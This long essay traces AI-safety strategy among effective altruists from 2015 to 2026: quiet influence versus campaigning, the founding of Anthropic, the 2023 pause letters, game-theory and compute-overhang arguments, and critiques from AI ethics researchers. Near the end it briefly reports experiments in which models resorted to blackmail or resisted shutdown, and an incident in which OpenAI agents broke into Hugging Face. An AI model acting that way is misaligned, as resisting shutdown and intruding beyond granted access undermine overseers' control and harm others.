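The most persuasive reason for holding back was that campaigners had little to campaign for. Brundage thought research would do more good than advocacy because there were few good proposals to promote, though he expected advocacy might eventually become critical. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. But he thought existing systems posed few risks and did much good, and that regulating them would probably slow useful work or drive it underground or abroad. He was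 even willing to fund institutions that would argue against regulation for the foreseeable future, provided they analysed the question carefully. This was sensible in 2016, because campaigners who wanted to stop the training of systems above some level of capability would have had no obvious level to name.

People in both communities also worried that alarm would attract the wrong people to AI. A warning that AI could become the most powerful technology in history also gives people a reason to build it. Yudkowsky had wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as he heard of the idea. Musk spent years calling AI a threat to humanity and then, as The Standard recounts, helped create OpenAI to guard against it. Karnofsky noted that by 2016 the main funder of FLI's safety grants was putting his time and a good deal of money into OpenAI.

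So the worry was well founded, but it counts at least as heavily against quiet influence as against public campaigning. Musk spoke at the private conference in Puerto Rico. The founders and billionaires whom the movement tried to persuade privately were far more able to start an AI company and train a frontier model than voters frightened by a public campaign.

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) set out the Centre for Effective Altruism's theory of how ideas become distorted as they spread. It judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry and in how much detail, whether its audience is open to reconsidering, and whether the speaker can adjust the message after seeing how people respond. A long conversation does well on these criteria, while a political argument on Twitter fails all of them. Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the advice that some people should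 take well-paid jobs to donate. William MacAskill had defended it in a careful philosophy paper, but newspapers turned it into a call to join Wall Street and save the world. Vaughan feared that people who met a crude version of an idea would be harder to win over later. The Centre moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups.

Vaughan's headlines prove that journalists distort, but they do not show how many readers the movement lost for good or how many it gained. His model also suits effective altruism, a set of connected ideas, better than it suits a single demand such as "Do not build a machine you cannot control", which stays fairly accurate when people repeat it. Staying silent does not protect a message from distortion either. The organisers in Puerto Rico had shut reporters out, yet the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015)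 lists coverage of the letter by the BBC, the Financial Times, Wired and many others. A campaigner with more than six years' experience of using social media for social change later argued, in *Why we’re getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, that effective altruists were misapplying the model.

Rationalists had their own reason to avoid politics. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in *Politics is the Mind-Killer* that "arguments are soldiers" in politics. Once people know which side they are on, they feel they must support every argument for it and attack every argument against it. He blamed evolution, since being on the losing side could once get a person killed. He advised people who wanted to teach reasoning to avoid contemporary political examples, and to use Louis XVI if they needed a political one. He complained that an AI textbook puzzle about whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist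 would distract and annoy Republican students for no purpose. He added that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical, but the essay's title became a slogan for keeping politics out of discussion altogether.

The essay offers no experimental evidence, but most people who have watched a party conference will recognise what it describes. Campaigning probably does make it harder for people to admit that they overestimated the danger. But a salary and shares in an AI company also give people a reason to take sides, so the concern about motivated reasoning applies to safety researchers whose employers need to release a model as well as to protesters.

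Karnofsky feared hostility from AI researchers, whose help was essential to the field. If talk of danger seemed likely to bring regulation, researchers who opposed regulation might refuse to discuss the danger. His own inquiries partly reassured him. He and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 researchers, looking especially for sceptics, and had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. Most of those 25 had not thought much about the question. They found fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

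Researchers were also running campaigns. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) describes a movement against autonomous weapons that used mass open letters and viral videos. It also describes a threatened boycott in 2018 of a South Korean university, which soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The same year, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, and two months later the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Activism as such clearly did not put AI researchers off, but these campaigns opposed particular uses of AI. A campaign to halt the research itself would have threatened the signatories' own work, and on that point Karnofsky was probably right.

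The last fear was that if one American party adopted AI safety, the other might reject it. A partisan label is harder to recover from than a bad headline. Belfield's analysis gives this fear some support. He found that experts are most persuasive while an issue is new and officials still treat it as technical, and he expected AI to become more politicised and the window for influence to shrink. This favoured quiet advice in 2015, but it also implied that the advantage would run out. By October 2026 The Standard was describing EA as one of the most contested ideas in Washington, and many in the Trump administration blamed it for exaggerated fears of AI. Two decades of mostly quiet work had not prevented the label. Some members had also been campaigning by then, so nobody can say whether an earlier campaign would have brought it on sooner.

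### Speeding up protection, slowing down danger

In 2002 Bostrom had proposed a principle, differential technological development, that could have justified a more confrontational approach. It means speeding up technologies that protect people from existential risks and slowing down those that create them. This avoids the objection that nobody can stop progress for ever, because even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, they may still influence the order. The world is much safer, for example, if it has good vaccines before it has engineered viruses.

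The risk from AI depends on whether reliable methods of control arrive before the systems that need them. Suppose dangerous systems are 20 years away and the methods are 30 years away. Developing the methods ten years sooner would close the gap, and so would delaying the systems by ten years. On timing alone, neither option is better, yet effective altruists put nearly all their effort into speeding up safety research.

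They had some good reasons. 80,000 Hours guessed in a career review that only 20 to 50 people worked full time on technical safety, so a modest sum could double the field. Slowing AI down would have meant restraining a large industry in several countries, with no law or agreement to rely on. It would also have delayed benefits that Karnofsky took seriously, such as better medical diagnosis and fewer traffic deaths, and set the movement against the companies whose cooperation it was seeking. Open Philanthropy, for example, could hardly have asked OpenAI to welcome it every week while funding a campaign to stop OpenAI's research.

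That last reason is the most troubling, because the strategy itself created it. The more people took jobs at AI companies, the more the movement had to lose from a campaign against those companies, whether or not such a campaign was a good idea.

The two halves of the principle were also difficult to separate in practice. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They intended it to convey goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market. It made models more obedient and much easier to sell, so it is unclear which half of Bostrom's principle applies to it.

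A few people tried to slow AI development slightly, mostly by publishing less, though this could not delay a determined competitor for long. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep much of its new research private by default, and in 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months. Brundage's guide also covered the question of how open AI research should be.

### The founding of Anthropic

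In 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic as a company devoted to AI safety. Tallinn led its first funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried was another early investor. Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, had long been one of the most influential people in effective altruism.

The strategic argument was mostly the one Open Philanthropy had made for its grant in 2017: researchers need access to the most advanced systems to study how they fail, and governments and other companies listen to people who build them. But founders can decide how much safety work to do, whereas a director with one vote can only ask for more. Legg had warned Yudkowsky in 2008 that a group that held back would lose the race.

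The argument depends on whether a careful company changes what the others do or only adds to their number. Training large models costs a great deal, so a company at the frontier needs investors, and investors expect products. Any company's success gives its rivals a reason to hurry, even if that company is scrupulous. Anthropic's founders were in effect betting that their research and example would do more good than the extra competition would do harm. It was a strange way to pursue differential technological development, since it sped up both safety research and AI capabilities.

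### Results by 2021

By 2021 the quiet approach had produced a small research field with its own centres and a path for students. The field had no established journal, and safety researchers mostly posted papers online or submitted them to ordinary machine-learning conferences. Belfield lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, both from 2016, among the new groups. He also reports that the AI community contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies.

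Effective altruists can claim credit for only part of this. Belfield's "AI community" covers most politically active researchers, and his list also includes the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which belong to AI ethics. The movement has a stronger claim to the work of particular people. Helen Toner went from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy to help build the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which became a leading Washington think tank on technology and national security. Ben Garfinkel moved from the Centre for Effective Altruism to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and was running it by 2021. Still, the career review found only a handful of researchers working on long-term strategy and policy, a small number for a cause that its supporters ranked among the most important in the world.

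The most serious charge is that the movement helped create the companies now racing one another. The charge is weak for the OpenAI grant, because OpenAI already existed and, by Brundage's account, had commitments of over $1 billion. The $30 million grant was equal to about 3 percent of that. The EA Forum respondent recalled Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in, and rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. Hoffman's complaint about the endorsement still stands, because a reputation for safety helps a company recruit, and 80,000 Hours was sending recruits to OpenAI.

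The movement's ideas probably mattered more than its money in the founding of OpenAI, since Musk helped start it partly out of fear of uncontrolled AI. With Anthropic, both the ideas and the early money came largely from people in or near the movement, which makes the charge that the movement sped up the race much harder to answer. The net effect is uncertain, because Anthropic's founders might otherwise have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models. But the movement had avoided publicity partly for fear of attracting people to build AI, and by 2021 it had supplied some of those people itself. Its members began to argue openly about changing course in 2022.

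## 2022 and 2023: open letters, protests and the debate over a pause

In his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Scott Alexander tried to explain why people who think AI could end the world don't try to stop the companies building it. Readers of his posts on AI safety asked this question more than any other. In the opening section, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace see themselves as colleagues and go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that. DeepMind and OpenAI employed two of the biggest safety teams, and people worried about AI had helped to start the leading companies.

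Alexander found this odd but defended it, mainly because of the race. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most damage the companies that could be shamed, in which he included DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead would then pass to firms such as Facebook, whose founder had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. He asked whether readers would rather see OpenAI build a superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that if the real gap were thirty years, safety research might advance so far that even sceptics would use it. His argument depends on the size of that gap, which nobody could estimate well.

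Laws would at least slow all American companies equally. Alexander imagined a coalition of unions, civil libertarians, conservatives who distrust technology and campaigners against biased algorithms, with the big companies supporting rules that would crush their smaller rivals. American laws would not bind China, however. When he told AI policy researchers that an agreement with China sounded very hard, they asked whether it was harder than aligning a superintelligence, and he conceded the point.

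His other reason was that the companies had been good allies, paying for safety research and giving safety researchers access to their newest models. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or friendly, but if advocates turned on the companies, those researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim", but nobody seemed to have much of an alternative. When he asked policy researchers what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was working on it, or that it might be a secret.

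### Grace's answers to the objections

In December 2022, Katja Grace (2022), who ran AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. It went through the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. Her main complaint was that people around her had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet dismissed as unrealistic the idea of persuading others not to build a dangerous one. She used "slowing down" to mean anything from reducing funding to halting particular kinds of research until someone could show that they were safe.

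She answered the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology with a list of technologies that people have held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most countries avoid cloning humans or editing their genes, with little explicit coordination. Even without opposition, people can take a long time to pursue an invention. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. The list makes restraint look common, but few of the items on it would win a war, and several countries built nuclear weapons before there were limits on them.

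Grace gave her longest reply to the fear of a race, and began with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units, so each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose 10 units because the technology destroys everything. The average payoffs to you become:

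| | Other player doesn't build | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You don't build | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Your best choice is now to copy the other player. The same calculation works for any probability of disaster, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is more than zero only if *p* is below 45 percent. If your rival builds, building is better than abstaining only if *p* is below 90 percent. So both players race if *p* is below 45 percent, and neither does if it is above 90 percent.

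Grace admits that she invented the payoffs. If extinction is a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once *p* passes about 0.9 percent. But the 90 percent threshold doesn't change, because in this game a rival who builds exposes you to the same danger whether or not you join in. Someone who fears extinction therefore has a strong reason not to start a race but much less reason to drop out of one. Each side's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do, so Grace wanted people to talk to the other side. She pointed out that if China was the only thing stopping America from restraining itself, China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

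In a more detailed model, she supposed that AI had a 7 percent chance of causing doom, that the rival spent nothing on safety, and that the rival would get half the benefit of your safety work. The best policy was still to spend everything on safety, because making the likely winner half safe was worth more than a chance of winning. This result assumes that the rival would use the research, which a real rival might not do.

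Grace answered people who thought that coordination required something close to a world government by pointing out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, with no need for an agreement because nobody wants to eat it. Similarly, good information might be enough to stop people from building a machine that would kill them. But this works only for people who believe the information, and those most willing to build such a machine probably don't.

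Alexander had worried about betraying friends in the AI companies. Grace thought this had the ethics backwards. The median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent, so she thought many researchers might welcome more caution, and that none of them had a right to endanger everybody else. The companies might retaliate, but she saw fearing that as different from owing them loyalty. Even if safety researchers had to stay friendly, she argued, other people could campaign.

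Grace had some evidence, though it was thin, that the public could be persuaded. She had discussed AI risk with many Uber drivers and with her therapist without much trouble, and a makeup artist at Sephora had given her a long rant about it. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics belonged to intellectual circles close to her own. But she noted that people who worried about AI did not seem to think it the world's most pressing problem. She also guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would slow AI development a good deal.

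Others objected that a huge effort might delay AI by only a year or two. Grace replied that one year is eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go into something useful. She added that public opinion can turn in weeks, as it did in February 2020. Some people feared instead that AI research would stop and never restart, which Grace found so strange that she hardly tried to answer it.

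She was not troubled by regulators' ignorance either, because breaking something takes less understanding than making it work. That is true, but clumsy rules can obstruct safety research as easily as anything else. She admitted that the arguments could go either way on the claim that fast progress now is safer because it comes in smaller steps and gives researchers better models to study. But she doubted that having careful people work on dangerous systems helped much, since their good intentions make little difference if nobody can control the machine.

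Grace guessed in her conclusion that some attempts to slow AI would be worthwhile, but she mostly asked people to stop ruling them out without thinking.

### The letters of 2023 and the first protests

OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had not called for a slowdown in 2015, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Some researchers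 in AI ethics also rejected the letter because they thought it focused on imagined dangers and neglected present ones. Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, the same month the letter was published. In November Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) reported that no moratorium had followed.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time at the end of March that governments should shut down all the large computer clusters used for AI and impose an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for armies. They should also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. Countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant that states should use force to uphold a treaty, as they sometimes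 do with other treaties. But critics quoted the airstrike far more often than the treaty, the kind of distortion that had made effective altruists wary of the media.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that the world should give reducing the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei signed this one. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who had just left Google to speak freely. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the fear. The statement made it much harder to treat extinction as a fringe worry, but it proposed no policy, so the heads of AI companies could sign it without changing what their companies did.

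Both documents relied on famous signatories, while PauseAI was open to anyone. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht that spring, and a handful of supporters held its first protest in May outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. The group wanted an international agreement to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people knew how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. In September Holly Elmore led a protest at Meta's office in San Francisco, and in October PauseAI organised protests in several countries.

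### What counts as a pause

The Centre for Effective Altruism's Ben West hosted a debate about pausing AI on the EA Forum in September 2023. Alexander summarised it the following month in *Pause For Thought*. Thousands of people had signed the pause letter, including many of the debaters, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for the six-month pause it requested. Most debaters thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Alexander called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to support one or another of the positions behind it.

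In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), the policy researcher David Manheim asked what a moratorium would cover, when and how it would work, and what to do first. He wanted governments to start tracking large amounts of computing power, make clear that existing laws applied to AI, and commit to building an international system that could ban dangerous models. He did not want an immediate halt, which he thought nobody could monitor or enforce. He compared relying on companies to restrain themselves to turning on the sink to fight a fire. He also thought the technology would outrun any fixed rule, so somebody would have to keep making decisions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with most of this in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), although by Manheim's account Bensinger would ideally have liked a full stop.

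Alexander sorted the positions into five kinds. A **simple pause** starts now and lasts for a fixed time. A **surgical pause** starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leader can pause without losing its lead. In Alexander's example, if the West is two years ahead of China, it should pause for just under two years. One leading company could do this alone, but it might not know how close the danger was or how large a lead it had. A **regulatory pause** lasts until governments have built an agency that can examine powerful new models, much as drug regulators examine medicines. A **total stop** is for people who expect AI to deceive the examiners or to be dangerous even during the examination. The fifth position is **no pause**.

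Alexander defended a regulatory pause on the grounds that regulators predictably err towards prevention, stopping many good things along with the bad. His example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He claimed that America had had no major nuclear accident since the commission's creation in 1975, forgetting Three Mile Island in 1979. Still, the commission has been much better at preventing nuclear power stations from being built than at encouraging them. AI regulators that obstructive would be a good result for people who fear extinction, though not for those who fear only more spam.

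In an email to Alexander, Elmore objected that he had taken the distinction between a pause and a regulatory pause from her opponents. She and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, in which alignment research might succeed or governments might write effective rules. If alignment turned out to be impossible, people would at least still be alive. A later EA Forum post, *Deconfusing Pauses*, distinguishes a moratorium, which would need unprecedented international cooperation, from slowing down, which a country can do through ordinary regulation. This distinction would have helped the earlier debate, in which several participants attacked proposals that none of the others had made.

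### The overhang

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, by Nora Belrose, the researcher who thinks AI is easy to control, made the strongest case against a pause. She argued that people almost never get a complex system right first time, so alignment depends on testing ideas and correcting mistakes. A pause, she said, would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought alignment researchers had already been in a similar position before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when they had no general system to study and worked on theories that turned out to be useless or misleading. One commenter replied that MIRI's failure was no evidence against MIRI, because anyone who believes alignment is extremely hard expects most attempts to fail.

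Belrose also expected AI to leap forward when the pause ended, which the debaters called an overhang. A training run's results depend on its effective compute, which is the number of calculations multiplied by the training method's efficiency, or how much it gets out of each calculation. Suppose governments cap the number of calculations for two years while methods keep improving. If efficiency triples each year, the first run after the pause has 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute of the last run before it, with the same number of calculations. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the gain is 36 times. GPT-4's training used about 70 times as many calculations as GPT-3's, according to outside estimates.

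The debaters' own figures give a similar result. Matthew Barnett cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months. Belrose expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years. Together, these rates would give about 11 times as much effective compute for the same money after two years.

These calculations assume that nobody uses the better methods during the pause. If companies are allowed to keep training up to the cap, they will keep releasing better models, and the ninefold gain will arrive gradually. Such a fixed cap produces little overhang, but it also does little to pause AI development. The calculations also assume that methods improve at the usual rate even when nobody can test them at the largest scale. Alexander thought a pause would slow this improvement only very slightly.

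The most important assumption is that the cap disappears overnight. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling would prevent a jump while it lasted. To keep effective compute constant for two years, governments would have to lower the ceiling to a ninth of its original level, or to a thirty-sixth if methods improved faster. They could then limit growth in effective compute to threefold a year, so that companies took two years to use up the ninefold gain and more than three to use up the 36-fold one. A pause would also not leave AI further ahead than it would otherwise have been. If raw compute in the largest runs had grown fourfold a year with no cap, effective compute would have risen 144-fold in two years at the slower rate of efficiency gains, instead of ninefold.

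Belrose doubted that politicians would stick to a careful schedule, because other countries would be catching up and the pressure to lift the pause would grow. Zach Stein-Perlman, who favoured slowing AI in some circumstances, similarly wrote to Alexander that America might end a pause early because China was closing in, and then exploit the whole overhang at once. So the overhang is a serious problem for any pause with a fixed end, including the one in the Future of Life Institute's letter. It is much less of a problem for a regulator like Manheim's, which would approve or refuse each large model, as long as the regulator survives.

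### Whether a pause would last too long

Barnett worried that governments might pause AI indefinitely. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* he put the chance that they would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end, at between 10 and 50 percent. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA did in the 1970s, but others lead to lasting bans. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, which became part of a plan to close every reactor. Barnett thought a pause on AI would tend to last too, because nobody knew how to prove a system safe and people who feared for their jobs would want to keep the ban.

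A long ban would also get harder to enforce. If efficiency in all of AI doubled every nine months, as in image recognition, and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $600 ten years later. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers and stop researchers from sharing ideas. Barnett tentatively concluded that nobody could enforce a ban for more than a few decades without something like a global police state. He preferred compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for powerful systems.

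A commenter answered that governments would almost certainly drop the pause before they accepted a police state. Alexander agreed that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or keep them. But he was less sure that a long ban would need a police state, since Californians a century ago would not have believed the state could practically stop people building houses. Barnett replied that California's rules work no matter how many houses Switzerland builds, but a ban on AI fails if Switzerland trains an AI.

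In the comments on her essay, Belrose gave a catastrophe from failed alignment a probability of 1 or 2 percent. She put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked. On those numbers a pause would be a very bad choice, even for somebody who put the chance of catastrophe at a little over 10 percent, as Carlsmith later did. It looks very different to Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain without a pause. The estimate of tyranny therefore matters as much as the estimate of extinction, but Belrose gave much less argument for it. She called it a ballpark figure, and it rests on her belief that enforcement would very likely need a global government, although inspectors have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for half a century without one.

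Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, offered to bet up to $1,000 that in the past 150 years countries had never effectively banned a technology that was very powerful, profitable or useful in war. Manheim's counterexamples were human cloning and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Neither is a close match, since armies have no need for human clones and industry had substitutes for CFCs. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium was harder than he had argued, though not impossible.

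In *We're Not Ready*, published in late October 2023, Holden Karnofsky worried that rules full of loopholes might leave compliance to people's sense of honour, so that those most concerned about the risks would drop out while everyone else raced ahead. He found it hard to say whether various partial pauses would be good at all. Quintin Pope, Belrose's frequent co-author, was more afraid of concentrated power and opposed any rules that would leave advanced AI to a few supposedly safer companies.

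### Whether to ask the public

Elmore thought effective altruists were ignoring their best asset, public opinion. They had plenty of practice at talking to companies and officials but very little at running protests, advertisements and campaigns. By Alexander's summary of her case, the public in most Western countries hates AI and wants to stop it, which in a democracy helps anyone with the same aim a great deal. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists 263 points for Elmore's post, 141 for Belrose's and 90 for Barnett's. Points record how much readers value a post, so some of those who voted for hers may have opposed a pause. Elmore later broke with the movement.

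Dislike of AI is an unreliable basis for a campaign about extinction, however. People may hate AI because of spam or job losses and be content with laws against those. Alexander expected support for a ban to collapse once it affected people's laptops and gaming computers. Opinion also differs between countries, and Belrose noted that China's public was among the most optimistic about AI. Grace had already answered part of this, arguing that campaigners who only want to slow AI down can accept help from people who want the same thing for other reasons.

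A month after the debate, Stephen Clare (2023) argued in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* that safety advocates would get further by asking for reasonable protections than by demanding a pause, which makes them look extreme. He drew this lesson from people who oppose new housing near their homes. They rarely say they are against houses, and instead ask for houses that are affordable, look nice and leave room for birds. Such requests are hard to argue with, and if hardly anything gets built as a result, no one has to defend a ban.

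Clare's tactic may well work, but it is a poor fit for communities that value saying what one believes. It is honest for people who would be happy to see AI continue under those protections, but people who privately want AI to stop would be misleading the public. Two days later, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked that kind of silence in a post called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which EA Forum readers voted down to a score of minus 5.

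### How the disagreements look in 2026

After the debate, Manheim thought that the two sides mostly shared values and differed in their predictions, some of which have been tested in the three years since. Belrose was right that researchers would learn more from stronger models. They could not have used GPT-4 in the same way for the 2025 experiments on whether models would resort to blackmail, resist shutdown or distinguish tests from real use. But her confidence that alignment was going well now looks less justified, partly because of what those experiments found.

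She and Barnett were also right that a fixed cap on compute would not reliably prevent more capable models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which outperformed the original GPT-4 with, on outside estimates, about a sixth of the training compute. A cap set in 2023 at the amount used for GPT-4 would not have stopped it. V3 was also some evidence on whether China could do cutting-edge research of its own, a question Alexander had left open in 2023 when he wrote that it had so far only copied American advances.

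Alexander has become less worried about the race. He argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt America. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply by a critic who accepts much of the argument, his main figures are that America has about ten times as much computing power as China and that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. His argument is a good answer to people who oppose every regulation because of China, but it doesn't help much in defending a pause, since two years without large training runs would set America back far more than a 2 percent rise in training costs.

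Opinions have changed most on whether a pause is politically possible. In 2023 Monroe treated one as practically impossible. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and afterwards *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* said that a pause or slowdown seemed "pretty likely". That July, employees of AI companies also used *Pacing the Frontier* to call for a slowdown. No government had imposed a moratorium by October 2026, so there is still no evidence on whether one would become a permanent ban or lead to tyranny. Many people in Washington now blame effective altruists for exaggerating the danger, so Clare's warning has held up better than the hope that a good argument would be enough.

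In hindsight, a later pause looks better. The six months proposed in March 2023 would have ended that September, long before the systems that alarm people now existed. Even a two-year halt would have ended in March 2025. Supporters of a surgical pause can fairly say that either would have used up time and goodwill too early. But a late pause also needs somebody who can count the chips, test the models and order a stop. Manheim was right that governments had to start building that capacity years ahead, because it is much harder to build in an emergency.

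*Misaligned Incentives* was written by someone who supported a pause in AI development but became more wary of the idea after discussing it with a contributor to Anima Labs.

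## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), whose authors then attacked the letter. The paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, argued that large language models string words together without understanding them and repeat the prejudices in the text they learn from. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell on the letter: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She thought the letter's priorities suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor.

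Researchers in AI ethics had made this objection to effective altruists before, and many still do. It is partly a moral judgement, but it also includes predictions about what people worry about, what funders pay for and what legislators do. Since 2023, a few researchers have tested some of these predictions.

### What the critics wrote

Four months before the letter, Gebru published an essay in Wired called *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. She had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until she lost her job in a dispute over the parrots paper, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She argued that effective altruists were doing something worse than distracting from present harms, because their money and ideas were pushing researchers to build ever more general and powerful systems. In her view, a movement that talked about safety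 was helping to spread harmful products. Anthropic's origins give this charge some support.

The four authors' reply to the pause letter, which DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, is more specific. They complained that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted to give a say to people AI already affects, such as migrants facing automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs. They agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media. They denied that the race to build bigger models was inevitable, much as Katja Grace had three months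 earlier.

They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that it exaggerates what the products can do and shifts blame from the companies to the machines. This is a fair criticism of the letter's wording, but it weakens the underlying argument less. A machine without a mind can still get out of control and do harm, and whoever built it is still responsible for that harm.

In May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been describing AI's present risks for years. In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price quotes its main accusations in his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The editors compared warnings of extinction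 to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention from the real issues. They also claimed that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), written the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, argues that if the signatories really believed that today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This argument is awkward for Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but not for Yudkowsky, who had demanded something very similar in Time two months earlier.

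Most of these critics thought the danger was imaginary or very remote. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's 2025 argument is more persuasive because it works even if the danger is real. They point out that the boundaries of a research field determine who counts as an expert in it, what its funders pay for, and whom politicians ask for advice. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophes, a specialist in biased hiring software does not count as a safety expert and may never be consulted. This can happen without anyone intending it. They conclude that political discussions of AI safety should include researchers on both social and catastrophic harms.

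### Attention, money and regulation

The word "distraction" covers three separate claims. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, made two of them in October 2023, when she objected that talk of hypothetical harms diverts both resources and legislators' attention.

Talk of extinction could draw public attention from present harms by making people worry less about discrimination or misinformation, or by leaving less room for these subjects in the media. Experiments can test the first possibility. Testing the second would require counting news stories over time to see whether stories about bias became rarer when stories about extinction became common.

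The claim that preventing extinction takes research and money away from present harms is usually called crowding out. If funders spend an extra $1 on preventing extinction, crowding out is complete when spending on present harms falls by $1 as a result, and absent when it doesn't change. Spending on present harms could also rise, if the new interest in AI brings in money for both. The size of the effect cannot be worked out from budgets alone, because it depends on what the funders would otherwise have done.

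The last claim is that fear of extinction leads legislators to write rules that suit large companies. A $5 million licence adds half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion project but doubles the cost of a $5 million one, so a big company may be happy to pay for it. The best evidence on this would be successive drafts of laws and records of what each company lobbied for. Critics disagree about how talk of doomsday affects regulation. Nature's editors thought it weakens the argument for regulation, whereas people who fear expensive licences expect it to produce too much regulation of the wrong kind.

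These claims can be true or false separately. Voters might go on worrying about misinformation while every new research grant went to alignment.

### Three experiments on public concern

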